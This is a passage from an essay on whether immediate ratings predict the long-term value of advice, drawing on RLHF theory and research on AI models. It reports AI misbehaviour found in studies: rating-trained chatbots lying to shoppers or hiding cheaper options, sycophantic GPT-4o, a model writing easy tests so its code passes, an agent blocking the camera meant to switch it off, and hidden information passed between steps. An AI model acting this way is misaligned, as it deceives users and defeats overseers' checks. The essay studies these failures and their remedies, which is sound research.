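Some of the disappointment would occur even if planners were unbiased, as *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls – Deception or Selection?* (Eliasson and Fosgerau 2013) argues. Governments tend to build the projects with the best appraisals, and an appraisal can be high because the project is good or because the appraiser happened to err in its favour. Suppose that projects' true values have a standard deviation of 1 and that each appraisal adds a random error with the same standard deviation. The tenth of projects with the highest appraisals will have an average appraisal 2.48 above the mean, but an average true value only 1.24 above it. A government that built these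 projects would find that they fell short of their appraisals on average, but they would still be much better than projects picked at random.

In *Does Uncertainty Make Cost-Benefit Analyses Pointless?*, Asplund and Eliasson (2016) tested how much errors in appraisals affect the choice of projects. They took real infrastructure plans from Sweden and Norway, added various kinds of error to the appraisals, and simulated which projects the governments would have chosen. The choices and their total benefits changed little, even when the errors were large. Appraisals that poorly predict what a project will deliver can therefore still be a good way to rank projects.

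This defence is weaker when governments compare projects of different types, because average forecast errors differ greatly between roads and railways. A railway with a forecast ratio of 1.5 looks better than a road with a forecast ratio of 1.2. If each forecast had the average error for its type, the real ratios would be 0.71 for the railway and 0.93 for the road, so a government that relied on the forecasts would have built the worse project.

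## What happens when AI advice is trained on immediate ratings

A government that relies on appraisals chooses among projects that planners have already designed. An AI developer can also use ratings to change the adviser, by training a model to give advice that people rate highly. This training uses an *immediate-rating objective*, which rewards the adviser for the immediate rating rather than the outcome. Ratings then have to predict outcomes for the advice the model learns to give, as well as for earlier advice.

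### How ratings become a reward

The usual method is RLHF, which works as follows:

1. Developers take a model that can already produce fluent text and train it to imitate examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developers collect thousands of these choices.
3. They train a second model, called a *reward model*, to give every answer a score that fits the raters' choices.
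4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Developers commonly assume that if two answers have scores a and b, a rater prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred by raters. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. A score can therefore reflect anything that swayed the raters, including accuracy, length, confidence and flattery, but it reflects an outcome only if the raters foresaw it.

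In the fourth step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly because the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

p × e^(r/β),

where p is the answer's probability under the original model and r is its score. Suppose that the original model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and that 73% of raters prefer the flattering one. When β is 1, the trained model flatters 73% of the time. When β is 0.2, it flatters more than 99% of the time. A moderate preference among raters can become something close to a fixed habit in the model.

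Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the first model directly on the raters' choices. It is designed to reach the same ideal result, so it depends in the same way on what raters can judge.

### How training can undo a rating's validity

A simple model shows how a rating can predict benefit well beforehand and still be a harmful target. Suppose that an answer's rating is q + s and its benefit to the user is q − s, where q is quality and s is flattery. The two are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The correlation between rating and benefit is then

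(1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6,

which is higher than most of the validities in earlier sections.

When ratings predict outcomes with a validity of 0.6, picking the best-rated of a hundred existing answers works well. But training on those ratings can produce answers unlike any of the hundred. For example, it might raise average quality by 0.5 and average flattery by 3.

| | Quality | Flattery | Rating | Benefit |
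|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-rated of 100 existing answers | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.80 | 1.68 |
| Average answer after training | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 | −2.50 |

The trained model gets higher ratings than the best of the old answers but leaves users worse off than the average old answer did. This is *over-optimisation*, which means raising a measure so far that what it stood for stops improving or gets worse.

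Checking the validity again on the trained model's answers would not reveal the problem, just as it would not if every adviser shifted an hour from planning to charm. If the new answers vary as much as the old ones did, the correlation between ratings and outcomes among them is still 0.6. Across an equal mix of old and new answers, it would be −0.41.

The harm in this example depends on the assumption that flattery is easier to increase than quality. If training followed the ideal formula exactly, it would raise each in proportion to its variance, so quality would rise four times as much as flattery and users would benefit. Problems start when quality reaches a limit but flattery can still increase. Training can always teach a model to praise a client's plan more warmly, even though it can't teach the model what shares will earn over the next thirty years. The harm from training on immediate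 ratings therefore depends partly on how much the quality of advice can still improve.

### Chatbots that misled shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested whether this happens with real language models. Their theory compares two ways of valuing advice. The *foresight value* is what the user, after talking to the adviser, expects the advice to be worth. The *hindsight value* is what a separate model of the world predicts it will be worth. The adviser's words can raise the foresight value, but they can't change the world model's predictions of what a given choice will bring. The world model can still reward the wrong advice if its predictions are inaccurate for other reasons.

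To train on hindsight value, the researchers simulated a user who took advice from a chatbot and made a choice. A language model then simulated the result, which the evaluator saw before rating the chatbot. For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation. In both cases, Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, stood in for human evaluators.

Most of the tests involved online shopping. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010 but had no resolution listed. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended C.

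The researchers scored the customer's *true utility* as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that did not meet the requirement. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying A instead of C would have scored 0.77. For one small model, Llama-2-7B, training on immediate ratings brought satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71, worse than if customers had bought nothing. With hindsight training, satisfaction was only 0.41, but average utility was 0.18.

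Hindsight training also worked, though less well (a utility of 0.12), when the small chatbot simulated the outcomes itself. This supports the claim that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate as long as the adviser's words can't affect it. The researchers found the same pattern in simulated restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two versions of a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random from a test set of 1,200 and, for each scenario, assigned ten people to each version. Participants learned what they needed to buy, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

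| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the chatbot that left people worse off and the one that helped them differed by 0.05, about a third of the standard error of that difference. A developer who compared the two only by ratings at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

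Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but had no significant correlation with it among users of the other version (p = 0.47). With 100 users per version, these p-values correspond to a validity of about 0.34 for the first and within 0.07 of zero for the second, though the true value of the second could easily be as high as 0.2. Unlike in the example with q and s, training on immediate ratings seems to have lowered the validity itself. One plausible reason is that a good answer is no longer evidence of a good product when the chatbot gives good answers about every product.

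The experiment is strong evidence that training on immediate ratings can cause this kind of harm, but weaker evidence about how often it does. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of the time, and much stronger models have appeared since. Participants weren't spending their own money and couldn't check the chatbot's claims, whereas some professional raters look facts up. All the results came from ten scenarios.

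Using a language model in place of human evaluators seems a smaller problem. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

This experiment differs from long-term advice most in its timescale. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, including the "outcome". The chatbot also had information from the start about whether a television has 8K resolution, while nobody knows what a pension will be worth in thirty years. The experiment shows what happens when an adviser can hide a known fact from the rater, which is only part of what goes wrong in long-term advice.

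### How far ahead hindsight must look

Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a rater can miss if she sees only part of the outcome. Suppose that a user values each year's well-being at γ times the year before. If the evaluator sees what happens up to year N, the part that she misses can be at most a share

γ^(N+1)

of the largest possible difference between two plans.

If γ is 0.95, an evaluator who sees one year ahead could miss up to 90% of what matters, and one who sees thirty years ahead could still miss up to 20%. These are worst cases, because two plans may do equally well in the years she doesn't see. But a simulation long enough to judge advice about buying a television is too short to judge advice about a pension, and a longer one has to rely on forecasts of investment returns, health and policy that may be poor.

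Even a complete simulation of the chosen plan can leave out the alternative. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only A, calling it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and the racks did adjust. A customer in this position sees no reason for regret, because she never heard about the cheaper machine and the simulated outcome doesn't include it.

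The researchers call this *partial hindsight*. They also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the evaluator sees everything about all the options. Oracle hindsight fits the definition of an outcome as a comparison, but for most long-term advice it requires simulating what would have happened if the client had chosen differently.

### Whether personal advice from AI helps people

Trials that follow people for weeks come closer to measuring real consequences. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population, and each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. They randomly assigned about one in nine participants to talk about a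 hobby or interest, and the rest to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. People were no less likely to follow advice when it was harder to reverse, took more time or had larger consequences. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

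The advice did not make participants feel better than a chat about hobbies would have. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score, which has a standard deviation of roughly 1 across people. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The trial therefore rules out all but a very small average advantage of the advice over the hobby chat.

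The advice may still have helped. A person who rewrites her CV on GPT-4o's advice may get a better job a year later, which a well-being score after three weeks would miss. Talking about a hobby may also do people some good, so comparing the advice with hobby conversations could hide its benefit, and the trial had no group without a conversation. The trial also can't show how rating-based training affected GPT-4o, because every participant used the same model with different instructions.

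Participants rated the advice immediately after the conversation, so the trial could help show whether such ratings predict later benefit. However, the published analysis relates the ratings to whether people followed the advice, not to how their well-being changed. People who rated their intention to follow the advice one point higher had almost twice the odds of following it. Once the analysis accounted for this intention, ratings of how valuable or safe the advice was did not clearly help predict whether people followed it.

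Indirect evidence suggests a weak link between people's ratings of their intention to follow advice and their well-being. Those who rated their intention highly were more likely to follow the advice, and people who followed it improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. But people who followed advice about their hobbies had an advantage of 0.17 over those who didn't. The link may therefore reflect differences between people, such as how ready they were to change something in their lives, rather than differences in the quality of the advice.

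The institute could test the link directly with the data it has. With almost 2,000 people in the advice groups at follow-up, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.06. The result would still need careful interpretation, for the same reason that patients' satisfaction and self-reported good health are weak evidence that their doctors are good.

Later ratings did not help much either. At the follow-up, the researchers asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. The average answer was about the same for personal advice as for advice about hobbies, and in both groups people who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. Like the men from the Cambridge-Somerville programme, participants did not know how they would have felt after a different conversation.

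### How ratings change over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared people's first impressions of a language model with their later ones. They altered the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm, talkative and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

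In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on short-term preferences overestimates long-term approval of a warm style.

The order did not reverse, though, so a developer who waited a month for ratings would still have chosen a warm version. That choice would not have improved users' health. After four weeks, people who had used warm and cold versions had almost identical emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), and their loneliness and social contact did not differ significantly.

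Measuring how much people wanted to come back would have been no better. Warm versions of the AI made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship. The researchers classified 23% of all participants as coming to want the AI more and like it less over the month. A company that treated return visits as proof of good advice could mistake this attachment for benefit.

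Whether the ratings favored warmth depended on the question. Participants rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month, so a question about helpfulness would have correctly shown no advantage for warmth, but a question about how engaging the conversation was would have wrongly shown one.

A comparison of topics supports the same conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics with the AI. At first, people found the personal conversations more engaging and the AI more likeable. A month later, those who had discussed personal matters had worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). Averaged over the month, they had also rated the AI about four points less helpful. The difference in health is tiny, and a comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests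 that discussing politics helped, not that discussing personal matters hurt. Even so, the helpfulness ratings matched the outcome better than the first likeability ratings did.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI model knows more about the user. The Google DeepMind researchers asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information.

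Personalisation affected how people shared information and received advice. But their views of how competent and useful the AI was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly through repeated use, whichever version they had. This makes ratings harder to use as a reward. If people rate the fifth conversation higher than the first because the AI is familiar, a developer who compares new users of one model with regular users of another could wrongly conclude that the second is better. The trial lasted less than a week and measured mostly attitudes, so it can't show whether the advice improved anyone's relationships.

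In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, giving GPT-4o personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. At follow-up, people who got personalized advice had slightly better well-being than those who got impersonal advice (by 0.05), but no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

### Flattery as a way to earn ratings

In AI research, *sycophancy* means a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Like the variable s in the over-optimisation example, it can raise a rating while lowering the value of the advice.

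Something like this happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

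Before the release, trials with a small share of users had looked good, while some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable ratings. The case fits the theory well, but it is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and several changes happened at once. It also shows that people can quickly notice blatant flattery, though a subtler change might have stayed in place.

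In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng and colleagues found that leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants considered a conflict with another person and received either flattering or more balanced responses from an AI model. Those who received flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

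In this controlled comparison, the advice that people rated higher immediately also had a worse effect. The effect was on what people intended to do, and some of them may have been right not to apologise. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice made people less satisfied with their interactions with others.

The evidence on whether flattery makes people follow advice is mixed. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between a conversation's overall sycophancy and whether the user followed the advice. When they examined particular kinds of sycophancy, they found that users followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery and more attempts to win their approval. They had not planned this analysis, and people who seek praise may both receive more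 of it and follow more advice.

Using better raters may not remove the problem. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare answers to 50 Reddit requests for help with self-discipline. Without being told who had written each answer, the raters preferred those by GPT-4o and GPT-5 to Reddit's top-voted replies. They also rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

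GPT-4o may have given better advice, since its answers also seemed clearer and better tailored to the person. The raters may also have partly liked the same quality that made the answers seem too eager to please. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody followed the advice. The AI models' lead over the Reddit replies grew when the raters ranked the answers by likely long-term benefit, but this ranking is also an immediate rating. Asking raters to think about the long term changes what they try to predict but gives them no new information about it.

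### What immediate approval can prevent

All this evidence counts against rewarding an adviser for pleasing the person it has just advised. Under the sufficiency view, the adviser would instead earn reward for each step that an overseer approves beforehand. The main experimental test of this proposal is MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025.

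Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. If r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next and so on, training favours actions that maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An AI system can therefore learn to take a step that looks pointless or harmful now because it makes a large reward easier to get later. MONA cuts off this credit. It trains each action to maximise

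r₀ + A,

where A is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in future. The system plans only one step ahead, and the overseer does the long-term thinking.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed the tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depended on the overseer's approval and not on whether the program later passed them. The model trained with MONA wrote correct programs more often, even though ordinary training led to a higher measured reward.

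In another experiment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would switch the agent off once the box was in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more boxes for extra reward. The agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box. In a third experiment, on loan applications, MONA also stopped a model from passing hidden information from one step to the next.

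These results support the claim that training on immediate approval can prevent some harms that rewarding outcomes would encourage. The overseer didn't have to recognise the whole scheme, as long as she gave no special approval to its first step.

MONA also steers the system away from good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose one action will lead to a measured reward of 10, but the overseer expects it to be worth only 2, and she expects another action to be worth 3. Ordinary training would lead the system to choose the first action, while MONA would lead it to choose the second. This prevents harm if the 10 comes from cheating, but it wastes an excellent idea if the 10 comes from one that the overseer failed to appreciate. The training rule treats both cases the same way, so how much is lost depends on the overseer's foresight.

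MONA also assumes that the overseer judges each step before seeing its results. If she approved of actions because they later earned high rewards, those rewards would again influence training and give the system an incentive to scheme. She must also be able to tell when a single step is harmful, because MONA is meant to prevent schemes that take several steps and offers no special protection against a single harmful act, such as a persuasive lie.

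The shopping chatbot told such a lie. An overseer who knew only what the customer knew would approve of the claim that the cheap television had 8K resolution, and MONA would reward it. If she also had the list of features, she could reject the claim without simulating any outcome. The results of MONA don't contradict the case for hindsight, because Liang and colleagues studied a rater who knew too little about the product and Farquhar and colleagues studied a system that could gain by preparing a later deception.

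Long-term advice has both problems and a third, which is that some of the relevant facts don't exist yet. An overseer with a client's file could reject an adviser's false claim that the client's investments are guaranteed. She could also reject an early step whose only purpose was to make the client easier to persuade later. But if the adviser honestly assumed that shares would return 7% a year for thirty years, the overseer's approval would be only as reliable as her own forecast.

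## Ways to bring present ratings closer to later outcomes

Hindsight simulation gives raters an imagined outcome to judge. Other methods use real information, such as measurements taken soon after the advice, the views of skilled forecasters, or records of how earlier advice turned out. Reviewers can also limit their ratings to the parts of the advice they can check today.

### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

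A year after a client meets a retirement adviser, nobody knows what her income will be at seventy, but the firm can see how much she saves and what fees she pays. A *surrogate index* combines early measurements like these into a prediction of the late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to use one to estimate a long-term effect. Applied to advice, the method works as follows:

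1. Find older records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome. The people in them need not have received the advice.
2. Use these records to work out how the early measurements predict the outcome.
3. Give the advice to randomly chosen people, and take the same early measurements from them and from a group that did not get it.
4. Predict everyone's outcome from those measurements, and compare the two groups' average predictions.

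In the simplest version, the predicted effect of the advice is

γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …,

where each Δ is the advice's effect on one early measurement and each γ is how much the outcome changes with that measurement in the older records. For example, the records might show that clients end up with £60,000 more for each extra £100 a month they save, and £5,000 more for each 0.1-point cut in fees. If the advice raises saving by £20 a month and cuts fees by 0.2 points, its predicted effect is £12,000 + £10,000 = £22,000.

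The firm could include the client's immediate rating among the early measurements. It could then use the older records to estimate how much weight to give the rating once saving and fees are known, which might be very little.

The method needs three conditions. First, the groups with and without the advice must be alike at the start, which random assignment ensures. Second, *comparability* means that the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and the new trial. Third, *surrogacy* means that, among people with the same early measurements and background, knowing who got the advice does not help predict the outcome, so the advice must affect the outcome only through what was measured. The heart drugs in the CAST trial violated this third condition because they could cause a fatal rhythm while suppressing the extra beats. Advice to give up a guaranteed pension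 would also violate it if the firm measured only saving and fees.

Unmeasured differences between people can also bias the index. If disciplined people both save more and work longer, some of the benefit of working longer will appear in the old records as a benefit of saving. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for such cases. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a similar problem with later investments. If clients who made good early progress also got more help afterwards, the index will include the effect of that help in the effect of the early progress, and will overestimate what a single meeting can do.

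Comparisons with old records are especially doubtful for thirty-year advice, because the records have to cover people who were already saving thirty years ago, under different tax rules and with different pension products.

### The California job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. An earlier trial had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group, and researchers had followed them for nine years. In Riverside County, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those 36 quarters. The effect shrank over time, so an estimate based only on the first six quarters would have been 11.7 points.

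Athey and colleagues tested whether an index could correct this error by predicting the programme's effect in Riverside without using Riverside's later results. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over the whole nine years. They then applied what they had learned to Riverside's first six quarters of data and predicted an effect of 6.1 points.

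The test was easier than it sounds, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which did not need to be predicted. But the index was also close for the remaining thirty quarters, where its estimate implies an average effect of 5.0 points and the actual effect was 5.3.

The index gave only 1.1 points with one quarter of data, but 4.2 with three. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library that records which early measurements were enough for which kinds of programme, so that later researchers know how long to wait.

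Because the later results were available, the researchers could also check the conditions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy held well, because knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside had long-run employment about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early record. The estimate may still have been accurate because a gap that is the same for people in the programme and people outside it cancels out when we compare the two groups.

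The estimate depends heavily on the two conditions, and no one could have tested either without the later results. If we drop the surrogacy condition, the same six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

Many companies use a cruder method, the *autosurrogate*, which is described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). It takes the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as an estimate of the long-run effect on the same measure. In Riverside, the conversion factor would have had to be about 0.55 to turn 11.7 into 6.4, and nobody could have known that without long-run data from somewhere.

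### Tests over longer periods

In a talk, Bernard described an early test of the index on programmes that paid school students in Colombia. In one programme, students got $20 every two months for staying enrolled, plus $300 if they went on to college or university. He tried to predict the programmes' effects on higher education twelve years after they began. When the early measurements included whether students had enrolled in higher education by the eighth year, the index's predictions were close to the trial's results. When he used only secondary-school records from the first few years, it predicted almost no effect, even where the trial had found one.

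He concluded that the method works over four or five years but works poorly over about ten. The test can't show whether this is due to the longer wait or to worse measurements, because enrolling in a university happens later than attending school and is also much more closely related to graduating. The test was also lenient because, as a discussant pointed out, two of the three programmes had little or no long-run effect, so a method that tended to predict zero would have appeared accurate on them.

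Bernard and colleagues examined nine trials that had outcomes from 5 to 20 years after the start. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early measurements missed some of the ways the programmes helped people. The evidence on whether the bias grows with the horizon was inconclusive. They also found no sign that the bias was smaller when the early measurements predicted the outcome more accurately in the older data, so a firm can't assume that an index is safe to use just because it predicts well among past clients.

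The index did have one surprising advantage. Its standard errors were only 52% as large as those from the actual long-run outcomes, because it ignores much of the random variation in people's later lives. If a trial's own estimate has a standard error of s, the index has the smaller mean squared error when

0.05² + (0.52s)² < s²,

which is true when s is above about 0.06 standard deviations. In a simple trial with two equal groups, that means fewer than about 1,200 people. For small trials, the index could therefore be more accurate on average than waiting for the real outcome, if the average bias applies.

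### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

Bernard used the same trials to estimate how quickly such predictions get worse. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, he found that their error grew gradually and roughly in a straight line over horizons of 1 to 20 years. As with a fund manager's past returns, the more error a forecast contains, the more we should shrink it. If programmes' true effects vary around zero with variance v, and a forecast for year t has an error with variance e(t), the best estimate is the forecast multiplied by

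v / (v + e(t)).

Bernard extended the line far beyond his data to estimate when this multiplier falls to 10%. The post gives 561 years in its summary and 1,600 years further down, and he warns that such figures depend heavily on the choice of model. For advice, the multiplier at thirty years is more useful. If the error variance grows in proportion to time, it is 68% using the 561-year figure and 86% using the 1,600-year figure. If a plan is forecast to add £100,000, the expected gain would then be £68,000 or £86,000.

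These estimates are probably much too optimistic for ordinary advice. Bernard calls them his best-case estimates. He could correct the predictions for bias only because he had the real results. The predictions also used measurements taken after the programmes had started, which an adviser forecasting on the day of the meeting does not have.

### Rewarding an adviser for the index

A firm could also pay advisers according to a surrogate index instead of a satisfaction score. The closest evidence comes from *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which tested an index for deciding how a business should treat different customers. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing treatments by the index improved on the company's existing practice, but choosing them by revenue over the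 first one to six months produced no detectable improvement.

In that test, the index was used to choose among existing treatments. If advisers know that their pay depends on a client's savings balance after one year, they can raise the balance by telling her to stop paying off her credit card. In the older records, a high balance was a sign of good habits, but now it would partly reflect the bonus scheme. This breaks comparability, and the firm couldn't detect the problem from the index alone. The firm would have to keep changing or adding measurements, and keep following some clients until their real outcomes are known.

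### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Sometimes there are no useful early measurements. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose asking skilled forecasters instead, and rewarding them without needing to know the outcome. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median.

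The reasoning is that if the other forecasters are skilled and trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the true one. Karger and colleagues illustrate the risk that people will instead agree on an answer that took less work. In their example, three people must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Any of these answers is stable, because once the others have settled on it, nobody gains by changing. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the work, and expects serious work to lead everyone to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

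Effort is not enough if careful people share a mistake. In a simple version of the paper's model, a forecaster loses α(f − θ)² for being away from the truth θ, because she cares about being right, and π(f − m)² for being away from the other group's answer m. If she thinks the others will be too high by b, her best forecast is

θ + πb / (α + π).

If a rater can win a prize for matching the other raters, she may knowingly repeat their errors. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth and she thinks their ratings are 4 points too high, she will report a figure she thinks is 3 points too high. A bigger prize encourages more work but also gives her more reason to repeat an error she has noticed. Scoring forecasters by how close their forecasts are to their peers' has the same weakness.

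Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share a large bias. They make a similar argument about private information. A forecaster who finds a useful article has a reason to ignore it if the other group may not have seen it. But if each of fifty people in that group has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). These replies are more convincing for next year's events than for distant ones, because a record of short-term accuracy is little evidence that a group is free of bias about the distant future.

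### What the tests of reciprocal scoring found

In the first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York, less than four weeks ahead. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third in a random draw.

| Reward | Median error score (lower is better) |
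|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random draw | −0.34 |

Rewarding people for predicting the experts worked about as well as rewarding them for being right. It worked slightly less well on a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave. The experiment shows that the method can motivate people to do the research when good information exists, but it doesn't show what happens when the experts are wrong.

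The second study came closer to real advice. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The word "immediately" matters because governments are more likely to order people to wear masks when many people are dying. If the question had allowed the order to come at any time, forecasters might have predicted more deaths for that reason. Questions about advice need the same care, since clients who receive drastic advice are often already in trouble.

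The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but this agreement did not indicate that their forecasts of deaths would be too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Forecasters could misjudge the number of deaths and still rank the policies correctly, because much of the error could apply equally with and without each policy. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research and found mixed support for it. For instance, other studies supported the forecasters' judgment that banning gatherings of more than fifty people did little, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The orders in those studies were often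 looser than the one the forecasters considered.

Seven of the 19 participants who answered a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they estimated that the average difference was only about 15%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger and colleagues) recommends the method for long-range scenarios but acknowledges that its benefits may be limited to planning one to five years ahead. For a pension plan, a panel of independent, skilled reviewers would probably catch careless mistakes that one reviewer missed. But if the whole profession overestimates future share returns, the panel's members would be rewarded for doing the same.

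### Waiting for the outcomes

The most direct solution is to keep each rating on file and compare it with the outcome when it arrives. To detect a true correlation of r with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

3 + (2.80 / artanh r)²

cases, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 (for the significance level) and 0.84 (for the power). The last column of the table shows how long the study would take an adviser who sees 20 new clients a year, if each outcome arrives after thirty years.

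| True validity | Cases needed | Years until the last outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 31 |

A large firm could collect 194 clients in a week, but it would still have to wait thirty years for their outcomes. Taking all the clients from one week would also be unwise. If raters prefer plans with a lot of shares, their ratings will look like excellent predictors if the clients all retire in a boom, and terrible ones if they retire in a crash.

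Checking whether a new adviser or AI model has made the ratings less predictive of outcomes takes even more data. To detect a fall in validity from 0.3 to 0.1, a study needs about 360 cases before the change and 360 after it. For an AI model, thirty-year results would arrive long after the developer had replaced the model.

Keeping records is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and the records can later supply data for a surrogate index. A firm that measures its clients after one, five and ten years will start to learn within a decade which early measurements predict the later ones.

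### Paying advisers for results

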